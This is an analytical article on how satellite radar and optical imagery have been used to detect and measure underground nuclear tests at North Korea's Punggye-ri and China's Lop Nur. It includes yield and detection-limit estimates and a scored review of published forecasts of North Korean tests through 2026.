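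Deserts suit InSAR because they have few plants and little rain. Vincent, Larsen and colleagues (2003), in *New signatures of underground nuclear tests revealed by satellite radar interferometry*, studied the ground above past tests in Nevada. The ground had sunk by one to several centimeters across areas 1 to 2 kilometers wide, whether or not the test had left a crater. No other method could detect such a broad and shallow dip. The sinking continued for months or years, at rates that depended on local rock and groundwater.

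Vincent later led a study of Lop Nur. Intagliata reports in *Underground Nukes Leave Traceable Uplift* that the land above the sites of three underground tests from the 1990s gradually rose by about an inch (2.5 centimeters), but the bulge took four years to appear. According to the researchers, the shock waves cracked the rock near the surface, and years later water still hot from the explosions seeped up into the cracks and made the rock expand.

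The bulge might help researchers estimate the yield of an old test, but it appears far too late to alert them to a new one. Some Chinese tests of that period were also very large. *Geology of the Chinese nuclear test site near Lop Nor* gives a reported yield of about one megaton for the test of 21 May 1992. A 500-ton test would release 1/2,000 as much energy and heat far less water, so it probably wouldn't produce a measurable bulge of this kind.

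### The North Korean test of January 2016

Wei (2017), in *Location and source characteristics*, tried the method at Punggye-ri with images from two satellites. The Sentinel-1 images had decorrelated, but the ALOS-2 images showed possible movement on Mount Mantap, the peak above the tunnels. Wei described this as the first measurement since 1992 of ground movement related to a nuclear test.

Wei offered two explanations. The test may have triggered a landslide that moved about a square kilometer of the western slope by up to 10 centimeters, or the explosion may have lifted the ground. If the explosion lifted the ground, the device was 420 to 700 meters deep and made a cavity 23 to 27 meters in radius, and the yield was 11.6 to 24.4 kilotons.

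A landslide and an uplift can look the same because the satellite measures only movement along its line of sight:

movement toward the satellite = uplift × cos θ + sideways movement × sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the line of sight and the vertical, and the sideways movement is the part directed toward the satellite. At 40 degrees, 5 centimeters of uplift and 6 centimeters of sideways movement would each bring the ground about 4 centimeters closer to the satellite. Images from another direction could distinguish uplift from sideways movement, but Wei had too few.

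The Royal Astronomical Society, whose journal published the paper, considered uplift likely. The yield calculated from uplift agrees with seismic estimates, but the highest value in Wei's range is twice the lowest, so the agreement is fairly weak evidence. The location doesn't settle the question either, because a landslide triggered by the explosion would also be near it.

### The North Korean test of September 2017

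The next test measured by satellite was roughly ten times as large and moved the mountain by meters, which is too much for InSAR. The software follows fringes from one pixel to the next, but Baek and colleagues explain that near this explosion the phase changed by more than a full cycle between neighboring pixels, so the software could not follow the fringes there.

Researchers turned to offset tracking, which ignores the phase. Software matches a small patch of light and dark pixels between images taken before and after the test and measures how far it has shifted. This is less precise than InSAR but can measure much larger movements. It measures movement along the satellite's flight path as well as along its line of sight.

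Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap*, applied offset tracking to images from the German satellite TerraSAR-X. The images had a resolution of about 1.1 by 0.45 meters, and the method could measure shifts as small as about a tenth of that. By combining passes from different directions, the researchers mapped the movement in three dimensions and found that the top of the mountain had spread outward by up to 3.5 meters and its center had sunk by about half a meter. ALOS-2 images had decorrelated over about 9 square kilometers, a rough indication of how much ground the test disturbed.

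Landslides could not account for most of this movement, because the ground had moved almost horizontally and not down the slopes. Optical images showed landslides, but they were only 10 to 100 meters across and lay in existing channels. Baek and colleagues compared optical images taken on 27 August and 23 September and found that vegetation had disappeared from the summit and ridge. *Mountain, Militarized*, which also uses images from before and after the test, reports subsidence over 34 hectares.

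Wang and colleagues then looked for an underground source that would produce the same movement. An explosion followed by an immediate collapse explained the spreading, but it would have left the summit higher than the radar showed. They therefore added a third process, in which a larger volume of damaged rock slowly compacted, mostly without sending out seismic waves.

The best fit put the explosion about 450 meters below the summit, give or take 100. But water flowed out of the tunnel entrance after the test, so the tunnel probably sloped gently upward into the mountain. Given the entrance's elevation, the device would have been deeper, at 600 to 700 meters. Depth estimates from seismic waves alone can be even less reliable. Kitov (2021), in *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests*, estimated 1 to 1.5 kilometers, which is hard to reconcile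 with a tunnel that slopes upward.

Wang and colleagues estimated the yield by combining the depth from radar with the strength of the seismic waves. Their best estimate was 191 kilotons, with a range of 171 to 209 for depths between 350 and 550 meters. They also gave a wider range of 120 to 304 kilotons, which seems to include the uncertainty in the seismic analysis.

An Indian team led by K. M. Sreejith used ALOS-2 images and estimated a higher yield. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Space-based radar suggests North Korean nuke equivalent to '17 Hiroshimas'* gives the team's results as a depth of about 540 meters, a cavity 66 meters in radius and a yield of 245 to 271 kilotons. This range does not overlap with 171 to 209 kilotons, so at least one must be too narrow. The range of 120 to 304 kilotons covers both and is probably a fairer measure of how precisely radar determined the yield.

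Baek and colleagues needed more detail to find where the ground had collapsed. In offset tracking, small patches give a detailed but noisy map, while large ones give a smoother map that can hide a local collapse, so the team combined 36 maps made with patches of different sizes. The combined map showed horizontal movement of up to 5.15 meters and a collapse west of the explosion, where about 0.38 square kilometers of ground had sunk by some 69 centimeters. North Korea had released almost no measurements from the site, so the team estimated the error from ground away from the test that should not have moved. That error was about 3 to 4 centimeters, but it may well be larger on the shattered summit.

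### The earthquakes under Mount Mantap

About eight and a half minutes after the 2017 explosion, seismic stations recorded a second, much weaker event. Wang and colleagues placed it roughly 700 meters to the south. Its waves closely matched the explosion's waves turned upside down, as expected if rock had fallen inward. Wang and colleagues thought it was probably the collapse of part of the tunnel system. Kitov attributed it to the collapse of the cavity and the start of a chimney that did not reach the surface.

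A cavity may also collapse long after a test. Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov (2021), in *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, searched old records for signals shaped like those of known events at Punggye-ri, a method that can find tremors hidden in background noise. They found three tremors on 25 May 2014, 467 days after the test of February 2013. They suggested that the cavity had collapsed and formed a chimney that did not reach the surface, since no one had detected radioactive gas or particles.

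After the 2017 test, the tremors became more frequent. Kitov counted 22 between January and October 2021 and thought that the damaged zones around the last two explosions were interacting as their chimneys grew. In September 2026, Kim Kwang-hee of Pusan National University and colleagues published a different explanation in *Science*. Jeong (2026), in the Korean news report *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Tests Affected Faults and Led to Stronger Earthquakes*, says they found 1,399 local earthquakes between 2008 and 2025, concentrated along two faults. Activity began to rise about three weeks after the 2017 test, and the earthquakes became more frequent and stronger through 2025. The researchers concluded that repeated tests had damaged the rock and changed the stress on the two faults.

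Collapsing chimneys would not readily produce earthquakes along two lines, so faults better explain most of the later ones. Collapse could still explain the event minutes after the explosion. Jung (2026) reports in *N. Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* that the strongest earthquake so far had a magnitude of 3.4, and the researchers warned that the fault zone could produce a much larger one.

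The earthquakes also make the site harder to monitor. Metcalfe, in *North Korea's nuclear tests*, quotes the researchers' warning that the tremors "may complicate attribution" by making natural events harder to distinguish from explosion-related ones. Seismologists would have to pick out a small explosion at Punggye-ri from these tremors. Satellite analysts would have a similar problem, since a slope that slipped last month may have been loose since 2017.

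### How small a test could leave a trace?

None of these studies gives a minimum yield that radar can detect, but Wei's figures allow a rough estimate. Wei used a Mogi model, which treats the explosion as a small sphere swelling inside uniform, elastic rock. For typical rock, the ground directly above rises by:

uplift ≈ 0.24 × volume of the cavity ÷ depth²

A cavity 25 meters in radius has a volume of about 65,000 cubic meters and, at a depth of 550 meters, would raise the surface by about 5 centimeters. If the explosion that made it had a yield of 18 kilotons, the middle of Wei's range, each kiloton created about 3,600 cubic meters of cavity. The volume grows roughly in proportion to the yield, so halving the yield roughly halves the uplift. Doubling the depth cuts the uplift to a quarter.

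The table below applies this calculation to smaller tests. The shallowest depth is about the 600-foot minimum that the United States used in Nevada.

| Yield | Uplift at 180 m | Uplift at 300 m | Uplift at 550 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 27 mm | 10 mm | 3 mm |
| 500 tons | 13 mm | 5 mm | 1.4 mm |
| 100 tons | 3 mm | 1 mm | 0.3 mm |

A single pair of radar images can reveal about a centimeter of ground movement in good conditions. With many images from before and after the event, researchers can average out much of the noise and detect movement of a few millimeters. A 500-ton test 180 meters underground might therefore leave a measurable bulge in a desert. The same test at 550 meters probably would not, and a 100-ton test would be at or below the detection limit even at 180 meters.

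These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. For the 2017 test, the same calculation predicts about 80 centimeters of uplift, but the center of the summit sank by half a meter. The calculation also assumes that the ground movement in Wei's satellite data from 2016 was uplift. If it was a landslide, even a test of more than 10 kilotons may have raised the ground too little to detect.

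A collapse might be easier to see than a bulge, but small explosions make small cavities. By the same figures, a 500-ton test would leave a cavity about 7.5 meters in radius. In a test 180 meters deep, even a chimney ten times as tall as the cavity's radius would stop about 100 meters below the surface. Decoupling would leave an even fainter trace, because an explosion in an existing chamber pushes aside much less rock.

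More frequent images would help with movements near the limit. Sreejith's team had hoped to use NISAR, an American-Indian radar satellite that had not yet launched. It is now in orbit, and KeAi's *NISAR observations of how magma moved beneath Ethiopia's volcanoes* reports some of its results. But even a clear measurement would show only that the ground had moved, and a chemical explosion or a tunnel collapse could move it in the same way.

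No one appears to have published an InSAR check of Lop Nur for 22 June 2020, the date of the alleged Chinese test. Rodgers and Bermudez compared two optical images and searched seismic databases (*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*), and Kitov analyzed seismic records (*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, 2026).

A radar check is probably feasible. Lop Nur is dry, and in 2020 the Sentinel-1 satellites regularly imaged most of the world's land, with the data released for free. Radar could also cover far more of the site than the two optical images, which showed only the northern tunnel area. If the ground above a tunnel rose or sank between the last pass before 22 June and the first one after it, that would be strong evidence that something had happened underground. If the ground did not move, that would be evidence against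 a fairly shallow explosion of several hundred tons in solid rock. It would be little evidence against a deep or decoupled explosion, and the United States alleges that China used decoupling.

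## How well has imagery predicted events at Punggye-ri?

Analysts were usually right about construction at Punggye-ri, but their public warnings of an approaching test came months too early or were followed by no test. We can compare what they wrote beforehand with what happened because North Korea announced all six of its nuclear tests. We can't check claims about Lop Nur in June 2020 this way, because there is no agreed account of what happened there.

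### Four tunnels, two of them used

North Korea started building the site long before it had a device to explode there. Beyond Parallel studied declassified satellite images and a French SPOT image from September 1987, and concluded that construction may have started as early as 1985 or 1986, about 20 years before the first test.

The site has four tunnel complexes. Analysts used to name them after the positions of their entrances, but now mostly use North Korea's numbers.

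| Tunnel | Older name | Nuclear tests | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East Portal | October 2006 | Closed |
| 2 | North Portal | May 2009, February 2013, January 2016, September 2016, September 2017 | Closed since the 2018 demolition |
| 3 | South Portal | None | Reopened in 2022 through a new entrance |
| 4 | West Portal | None | Closed since the 2018 demolition |

Tunnel 2 leads under Mount Mantap, which the 2017 explosion badly damaged. Metcalfe reports no known plans for more tests beneath the peak, but North Korea could still test elsewhere at the site. Analysts now mainly watch Tunnel 3.

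### Before the six tests

Outside analysts published little regular work on Punggye-ri before the first two tests, and 38 North did not exist until 2010. The clearest public warnings came from North Korea. On 3 October 2006 its foreign ministry announced that the country would conduct a nuclear test, and the test took place six days later. In late April 2009 North Korea threatened a second test, which it conducted on 25 May.

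In December 2012, 38 North judged that North Korea could test within about two weeks of an order. The third test followed on 12 February 2013. 38 North's assessment of the site's readiness was sound, but it gave no date. North Korea gave a better indication of the timing on 24 January, when it publicly promised a "higher level" test.

The fourth test, on 6 January 2016, was a surprise. In December, 38 North had reported continued tunneling but had not warned that a test was weeks away. This time North Korea had given no notice either.

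A month later, 38 North found few if any signs of a fifth test but cautioned that one could come with little warning. In March, Kim Jong Un ordered a nuclear warhead test "in a short time," and the test took place on 9 September. The caution was sensible, but it didn't predict the timing, because it would have fitted a test in any month.

In early 2017, 38 North published an analysis of the site's potential for tests with "significantly higher yields." The reasoning depended on the height of the mountain. Up to about 800 meters (2,625 feet) of rock lay above the tunnel, and the American rule of thumb for burial depth can be turned around to give the largest yield that this much rock should contain:

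yield in kilotons = (2,625 ÷ 400)³ ≈ 280

North Korea's next test, in September 2017, had a yield between 100 and 300 kilotons by most estimates, far more than any of its earlier tests. The forecast of a much larger test was probably the most impressive anyone made about the site. It required only a terrain map and the tunnel's location, not sightings of trucks or cables.

Forecasts of when that test would happen were less successful. In March 2017, 38 North concluded that preparations were well under way. In April, The Verge's *Take a 3D tour of North Korea's nuclear test site* reported that experts suspected a sixth test was coming soon. North Korea did carry out the test, but not until 3 September.

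Analysts then turned to Tunnel 4. FXStreet's *Satellite images spot increased activity at N. Korean nuclear test site* (2017) relays a *Japan Times* report on images taken between 8 September and 1 November. 38 North had seen equipment, mining carts and netting being moved around the tunnel entrance. The newspaper took this as a possible sign of preparations for another test, but no test followed.

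### What the 2018 demolition destroyed

On 24 May 2018, shortly before Kim's first summit with President Trump, North Korea blew up tunnel entrances and support buildings at Punggye-ri. Foreign journalists watched the entrances collapse but could not check the full length of the tunnels behind them.

Satellite images had the same limitation. They showed rubble at the entrances and empty ground where buildings had stood, and that North Korea had left the headquarters building and the command center in place. Three years later, 38 North still saw little evidence that the explosions had destroyed the tunnels beyond their entrances. It reasoned that if the tunnels were intact, North Korea could probably reactivate the site by digging new entrances and replacing the buildings, which satellites would be able to see.

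For almost four years, nobody saw any sign of work to reopen the tunnels. In an image from 12 January 2022, 38 North found worn footpaths around the entrances to Tunnels 2 and 4, probably from security patrols or radiation checks. Rubble still blocked the road and a bridge, so people could reach these entrances only on foot.

### Reopening Tunnel 3

An image from 4 March 2022 showed very early signs of construction, the first at the site since 2018, according to Reuters' *Construction spotted at N.Korea nuclear test site for first time since 2018* (2022). An image from about seven weeks earlier had shown no construction, so analysts had detected the work near its start. 38 North had correctly expected that a reopening would be visible.

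Analysts found it harder to say how long the work would take. Reuters' *North Korea reactivating closed nuclear test site, satellite images suggest* reported that analysts at the James Martin Center thought the site was "many months, if not years" from being ready. The timing depended largely on the condition of the tunnels inside the mountain, which satellite images could not show.

North Korea left the old entrance to Tunnel 3 buried and dug a new one. In an image from 26 April, 38 North could make out the new entrance by its dark shadow. The group had seen only a small amount of spoil and could not tell whether the entrance was finished or determine the condition of the complex's two inner tunnels.

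More spoil would have helped analysts judge how much of the tunnel was blocked. If workers dug a 50-meter bypass around the blocked entrance, 4 meters wide and 4 meters high, they would remove 800 cubic meters of solid rock, which would make a pile of about 1,200 cubic meters. If the 2018 explosions had also filled 500 meters of tunnel with rubble, they would have to clear another 8,000 cubic meters. The small amount of spoil in April was consistent with a largely intact tunnel, but also with work that had barely begun. In May the workers spread spoil on the roads, and analysts lost their best way of telling these possibilities apart.

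By mid-June, Beyond Parallel believed that preparations at Tunnel 3 were complete, according to the CNN report *North Korea Continues Work At Nuclear Test Site* (2022). That was about 15 weeks after the first signs of construction. If Beyond Parallel was right, the James Martin Center's estimate was much too long, perhaps because the inner tunnels had survived in better condition than its analysts feared.

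Other work at the site suggested that North Korea meant to keep using it. By August, 38 North had counted more than 10 buildings added to the support areas since March.

### The work at Tunnel 4

In June 2022 Beyond Parallel also found construction materials and a new caisson wall, a kind of retaining wall, near the collapsed entrance to Tunnel 4. It described the work as "strongly suggesting an effort to re-enable" the tunnel for possible tests, according to EFE's *Satellite images 'reveal tunnel activity' at North Korean nuclear test site*.

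Summer rains set back repairs to the road, and the work reportedly stopped again in October 2022. In November the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported that North Korea had rebuilt the road but was not digging at the entrance (Park, in *IAEA: "Signs of Activity Continue at Punggye-ri Tunnel 3"*). By 21 April 2023 there were two small new buildings in front of the entrance, according to Beyond Parallel's *Punggye-ri Update*, but the entrance was still collapsed. In January 2024 Beyond Parallel reported no activity there.

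North Korea may have planned to reopen Tunnel 4 and then changed its mind, or it may have wanted only a usable road and some storage. The work did not lead to another working tunnel. Analysts can correctly identify construction and still misjudge what it will lead to.

### Warnings of a seventh test

In June 2022, South Korean and US officials said that North Korea might conduct its seventh test any day. By August, 38 North noted "wide speculation" about a test but saw little activity at Tunnel 3.

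An image from 17 October still showed no new activity at Tunnel 3. Jang reports in *North Korea Ready for Nuclear Test?* that some analysts took this to mean that preparations were complete, while others wondered whether North Korea would test somewhere else. On 20 October, Beyond Parallel assessed that the test would come "in the coming weeks" and described the lack of new activity as expected.

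According to some of the warnings, a test was likely by the US midterm elections on 8 November, but none had taken place by then. Beyond Parallel examined an image taken the day before the vote and found no significant changes outside Tunnel 3.

Analysts were more cautious in 2023. In January, 38 North reported cleared snow and footprints around the entrance but no sign of an imminent test. In April, it judged Tunnel 3 capable of a test "if and when the decision is made" but did not see the increase in people and vehicles that would suggest one was close. In June, Beyond Parallel also found no indications of test preparations, although it considered Tunnel 3 to have been ready for a long time.

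Shin and colleagues, who followed the site until March 2024, saw a few people and vehicles in the administrative areas and minor activity at the one restored tunnel, all consistent with maintenance. They described the site as probably in "standby mode" while North Korea's leaders decided whether to prepare a test or restore the site further. They thought North Korea could still improve the site's readiness, even if a test needed little more work. This differs somewhat from the American and South Korean assessment, cited by Beyond Parallel in January 2024, that North Korea had completed all necessary preparations at Tunnel 3.

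Warnings resumed in November 2025, when South Korea's Defense Intelligence Agency told lawmakers that North Korea could test "within a short period of time" if Kim gave the order. A writer for Daily NK, a Seoul-based news site, checked recent high-resolution images and found three of the four tunnels closed and no sign of an imminent test.

### The site in 2026

North Korea has not conducted a seventh nuclear test as of early December 2026. A very small explosion could conceivably have gone unnoticed among the site's many earthquakes, but North Korea has always announced its tests and uses them to demonstrate its power.

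The site's condition has changed less than one might infer from its buildings and roads. In September 2024, 38 North reported that floods had washed out bridges and limited access to the tunnels. It had detected no recent work at Tunnels 3 or 4. In an image from October 2024, Beyond Parallel saw well-kept roads and gardens at the command center. It also found that workers had torn down the engineering and support building just outside the new entrance to Tunnel 3 between April and June.

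The IAEA nonetheless reported in March 2026 that the site was ready to support a nuclear test, according to The Financial News' *North Korea secretly extracted plutonium to advance its nuclear program* (2026). Perhaps a test did not require the demolished building. But "ready" could describe anything from a tunnel that needs only a device to one that needs weeks of work.

In September 2026, the European Union expressed concern about the "continued preparedness" of Punggye-ri (*EU Statement on Agenda item 6*, 2026). It had used the same phrase in a November 2025 statement, quoted by a participant on the RAND Forecasting Initiative platform. The repetition shows that the official assessment has not changed, but it is little help in judging whether a test is getting closer.

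On 18 November 2026 IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that North Korea had extended a uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Work had begun in mid-September, and the outside was complete by late October. Neither AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) nor ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) mentions any change at Punggye-ri in its account of the statement.

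The IAEA's assessments are not fully independent of outside analysts' assessments. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009, and the agency now relies mainly on satellite images. When the IAEA and a think tank both call Tunnel 3 ready, neither has seen inside it. US and South Korean intelligence agencies may have better evidence, but they have not published enough of it for outsiders to judge.

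### Scoring the forecasts

The table separates claims about what the site could do from claims about when a test would happen. A warning is a hit if a test followed within three months, and a false alarm otherwise. A test is a miss if analysts did not warn that it was near.

| Date | Source | Claim | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2012 | 38 North | Could test about two weeks after an order | Test in February 2013 | Capability: right |
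| Dec. 2015 | 38 North | Tunneling continues; no warning that a test is near | Test on 6 January 2016 | Timing: miss |
| Feb. 2016 | 38 North | Few signs, but a test could come with little warning | Test seven months later | Too vague to score |
| Early 2017 | 38 North | Much larger tests possible | Much larger test in September | Capability: right |
| Mar. 2017 | 38 North | Test preparations well under way | Test more than five months later | Timing: false alarm |
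| Apr. 2017 | *Take a 3D tour of North Korea's nuclear test site* | Experts suspect a test soon | Test more than four months later | Timing: false alarm |
| Nov. 2017 | FXStreet | Possible test preparations at Tunnel 4 | No test; entrance demolished | Timing: false alarm |
| June 2021 | 38 North | Reopening probably possible, and visible | Construction seen in March 2022 | Capability: right |
| Mar. 2022 | Reuters, citing the James Martin Center | Many months or years from ready | Reported ready by June 2022 | Capability: probably wrong |
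| June 2022 | EFE, citing Beyond Parallel | Effort to restore Tunnel 4 | Entrance still closed in late 2025 | Capability: not borne out |
| June 2022 | *North Korea Continues Work At Nuclear Test Site*, citing officials | Test possible any day | No test | Timing: false alarm |
| Oct. 2022 | Beyond Parallel | Test in the coming weeks | No test | Timing: false alarm |
| Nov. 2022 | Beyond Parallel, relaying a forecast | Test likely by 8 November | No test | Timing: false alarm |
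| Jan. 2023 | 38 North | No test imminent | No test | Timing: right |
| Apr. 2023 | 38 North | No test imminent | No test | Timing: right |
| June 2023 | Beyond Parallel | No test preparations | No test | Timing: right |
| Mar. 2024 | Shin and colleagues | No active preparations | No test | Timing: right |
| Nov. 2025 | Daily NK | No test imminent | No test | Timing: right |

None of the six warnings was followed by a test within three months, so all six count as false alarms. Allowing six months would turn the two warnings from spring 2017 into hits and leave four false alarms. Some of the warnings were hedged, and an official who says that a test "might" come any day isn't strictly wrong if none does. But leaving out the two most hedged warnings, from November 2017 and June 2022, still leaves no hits within three months.

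Analysts failed to predict one test, the one in January 2016. The 2006 and 2009 tests came before regular public monitoring, so counting them as failures would be unfair.

All five statements that no test was close were correct, but these were easy predictions. Anyone who had predicted "no test next month" every month since September 2017 would have made about 110 correct predictions in a row.

These counts come from a small sample of published forecasts, which are not independent because the six warnings concern only three periods (spring 2017, autumn 2017 and June to November 2022). Dramatic warnings also get more press coverage than dull updates. The counts can't give a reliable error rate for satellite analysis in general, but they show that public warnings about Punggye-ri have been poor predictors of test dates.

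Analysts were better at judging capability. Three of their claims were right, one was probably wrong and one was not borne out. The most important capability claim, that Tunnel 3 is ready for a nuclear test, has been neither confirmed nor disproved.

### Would a decision to test be visible?

Analysts can reply that satellite images show whether a site is ready for a test, but leaders in Pyongyang decide whether to conduct one. By this argument, the absence of a test doesn't show that analysts were wrong to call the site ready, and the false alarms arose because other people took "could test" to mean "will soon test."

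This is a fair defense of 38 North's 2023 updates, which kept the two claims apart. It works less well for Beyond Parallel's October 2022 assessment. If a finished tunnel looks quiet whether or not a test is coming, the quiet cannot support a forecast of a test within weeks. The timing must have come mainly from other evidence, such as North Korea's missile launches and officials' statements. Publishing such a forecast alongside a new satellite image makes the forecast look better supported than it is.

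Another problem with the reply is that a decision to test can lead to visible activity, depending on how much work remains when the order comes. Imagery should show more people and vehicles around the entrance if crews still have to wire and seal the tunnel, but it may show very little if they have already done most of this, as was the case before the January 2016 test.

North Korea announced or threatened its first three tests less than a month in advance, and those statements were a better guide to the dates than any published image analysis. It gave no such notice before its January 2016 test, so official statements aren't a dependable warning either.

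Politics probably explains most of the pause since 2017. North Korea's six tests came about 26 months apart on average. At that pace, it would have conducted roughly four more by now. The blocked tunnels explain part of the pause, but North Korea blocked them itself and, if the official assessments are right, has had a usable tunnel since 2022.

False alarms would be easier to tolerate if forecasters gave probabilities and dates with their warnings. At the earlier pace of testing, the chance of a test in any given month was about 4 percent. A warning that correctly raised it to 20 percent would be valuable to a government, even though four out of five such warnings would not be followed by a test. "In the coming weeks" and "likely by 8 November" imply much higher odds, which the published images of Tunnel 3 did not justify.

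## What has China built at Lop Nur?

Since about 2020, China has opened up a new part of Lop Nur, with two drill sites, a probable tunnel, power lines and support buildings. It has also dug further into its older tunnels. Analysts agree on most of these findings but not on the purpose of the construction.

### The layout of the site

China's military calls the complex the No. 21 Experiment and Training Base. Shin and colleagues worked out its layout by matching satellite images to Chinese television reports and the memoirs of former staff. The living quarters are at Malan, a settlement with a military airport nearby. A former weapons research center at Red Mountain is now a tourist attraction.

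China conducted its first two tunnel tests, in 1969 and 1975, in the South Mountain and later ones in the North Mountain, where analysts now count five tunnels. Crews dug the westernmost tunnel after 2000, and Jeffrey Lewis pointed it out in 2009. Shin and colleagues infer that it has probably never held a supercritical test, but this assumes that China has kept to its testing moratorium, which is the point in dispute.

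The shaft area, now inactive, is flat desert where China began testing in vertical holes in 1978. The new area lies among canyons about 20 kilometers to the east. Renny Babiarz estimates that it covers roughly 10 square miles.

Two nearby installations are easy to confuse with the nuclear test site. One is an airbase where China tests aircraft. *China's Area 51 Is Undergoing A Massive Expansion* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) described rapid construction and large new hangars there. The base shares the name Lop Nur and stands on ground once used for atmospheric nuclear tests, but Shin and colleagues found no specific information that it supports the nuclear site. The *New York Times* article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser nonetheless listed a giant air base with a 3-mile runway, probably the same one, among the upgrades at Lop Nur. The other installation, farther south, is octagonal and appears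 to be a target range, with mock-ups of Western fighter jets, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### Explosives bunkers and renewed digging

Babiarz traced the site's revival to a group of old buildings that had become a modern, fenced complex by 2017. The complex included a bunker with lightning arresters and earth banks around it. Shin and colleagues describe what is probably the same complex, near the testing ground's headquarters, and say it began expanding as early as 2013.

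The banks, fences and lightning protection are good evidence that the complex stores explosives. They are little evidence of nuclear testing, because subcritical experiments also use explosives. Babiarz called the complex only a possible site for preparing nuclear devices.

In April 2020 the US State Department expressed concern about a high level of activity at Lop Nur throughout 2019, including extensive excavation and possible preparations to operate the site all year. Tate's *US concerned about China's activities at Lop Nur nuclear weapons test site* covered the statement alongside a commercial image from November 2019. Babiarz found clearer evidence of digging in an image from 2020, which showed trucks, bulldozers and piles of excavated dirt around the entrance of one of the main tunnels. He thought the tunnel could be used for small nuclear explosions or large subcritical experiments.

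### One new tunnel or several?

In July 2021 AllSource Analysis, where Babiarz then worked, shared Planet images of a "possible new tunnel" and new roads with the American broadcaster NPR. Babiarz told NPR that the tunnel's purpose was far from clear (Michigan Public's *A New Tunnel Is Spotted At A Chinese Nuclear Test Site*). Lewis thought the tunnel was probably for subcritical experiments, partly because the fairly small mountains there could contain only a modest explosion.

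A year later the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a "sixth tunnel" in an article that Free Malaysia Today reprinted as *Satellite photos show China’s new nuclear test site in Xinjiang* (2022). Satellite images showed large coverings on a mountainside, broken rock nearby, new power cables, and a building that could store explosives. Nikkei dated the first leveling of the ground to October 2020, the power supply to the first half of 2022, and the completion of the storage building to June 2022.

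No tunnel was visible under the coverings, but the rock piled next to them makes one a reasonable inference. Nikkei went further and wrote that the tunnel pointed to a planned resumption of testing. An unnamed AllSource expert told the newspaper that China could conduct "nuclear-related tests anytime," a phrase that could include subcritical experiments.

The article's other evidence is weaker. A paramilitary organization in Xinjiang had invited bids for 10 radiation alarms and 12 protective suits, officially for emergency monitoring. An order of that size would suit an ordinary emergency team. Nikkei also reported increased radiation in the vicinity but gave no figure or source. It wrote that China had conducted five underground tests, but the true number is more than 20. Nikkei may have confused tests with tunnels.

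The tunnel in the NPR story is probably Nikkei's sixth tunnel. Both stories drew on AllSource, and both match the timing and appearance of construction that Shin and colleagues saw at a spot in the eastern area from April 2021. That construction included a possible entrance cover and a spoil pile.

### The drill rigs

In December 2023, the *Times* published Babiarz's most important finding, a drill rig that was in the eastern hills in July 2021. He found a second drill site in 2022. He also found a new electrical substation and, at a support base, more than 30 new or heavily renovated buildings. About a hundred miles from the drill sites, he noticed what looked like a training ground for drilling crews, where the largest rig resembled the one in the hills.

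The article opens by describing a rig that "recently bored a deep vertical shaft." Babiarz estimated that the hole was meant to be at least a third of a mile deep, but a satellite image can't show whether the crew reached that depth.

Shin and colleagues also examined images of the two drill sites taken on several dates. The table lists what they saw in the eastern area and how they interpreted it.

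| Place | First seen | What the images show | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | April 2021 | Cover on a slope, possible spoil pile, sheds | Possible horizontal tunnel |
| Area 2 | July 2021 | Vehicles, building materials, construction waste | Support yard for the other areas |
| Area 3 | December 2021 | Tower under construction; clearer in August 2022 | Possible drill rig |
| Area 4 | July 2021 | Tower, gone by September 2021 | Possible drill rig |
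| Road to Area 4 | August 2022 | Sheds or containers; later, vehicles and possible mine carts | Possible start of another tunnel |

The rig in Area 4 appears to be the one Babiarz found first. Workers were still setting it up in July 2021 and had removed it by September, so they had at most about nine weeks to drill. Reaching a third of a mile (536 meters) would have required an average of at least 8 meters a day. That pace should be easy for a narrow sampling hole but harder for a shaft several feet wide, especially in hard rock. The crew may also have stopped before reaching that depth.

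The second rig seems to have stayed much longer. Work on its tower had begun by December 2021, and the tower was standing in August 2022. That would have left more time to drill a wide shaft, although the images don't show when drilling started or whether it was continuous.

A shaft for a nuclear test must be much wider than a hole drilled for rock samples, because it has to hold the device and its instruments. A hole 536 meters deep would produce about 1,700 cubic meters of rock if it were 2 meters wide, but only about 17 if it were 20 centimeters wide. The *Times* article gives an estimated depth but no width. Measuring the holes, or the rock removed from them, would help distinguish test shafts from geological drilling.

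### Later surveys

Between July 2023 and March 2024, Shin and colleagues saw vehicles and building materials moving around three of the five northern tunnels. Three red-roofed buildings went up in the tunnels' support area, and a new compound of unknown purpose appeared at the testing ground's headquarters. The eastern area changed little apart from traffic, mainly on the road to Area 4.

ROLES published its radar survey of the site in June 2024. The survey refers to an area with "multiple vertical tunnels," but it describes tunnel entrances with spoil piles beside them, so these are almost certainly the horizontal tunnels in the north. Two of the piles looked well kept and two were crumbling. An object, probably a vehicle or container, had moved since April. An optical image from December 2023 showed vehicle tracks at the fifth entrance.

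ROLES labels the tunnels differently from Shin and colleagues, so their findings are hard to match tunnel by tunnel. But both surveys found activity at three tunnels and little or none at the other two. Since one relied on radar and the other mainly on optical images, their agreement makes the finding more reliable.

ROLES then inferred a "high possibility" of nuclear tests, whether explosive or subcritical, from this activity and from China's need for smaller warheads. The need for smaller warheads is a reasonable argument about motive, but it isn't based on the images. ROLES is also unreliable on the site's history, dating China's move to underground testing to 1992, more than 20 years too late.

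### Do deep shafts mean large tests?

Analysts often associate tunnels with small tests and shafts with large ones. The main reason is that a larger explosion needs more rock above it. In a tunnel, the height of the mountain limits the depth, whereas a drill can go down as far as the equipment and the budget allow. Rodgers and Bermudez report that China's past tests in the northern tunnel area had yields below 10 kilotons. By the American rule of thumb, 10 kilotons requires about 860 feet of rock. Applied to a shaft of the depth Babiarz estimated, the same rule gives a maximum yield of:

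yield in kilotons = (1,760 ÷ 400)³ ≈ 85

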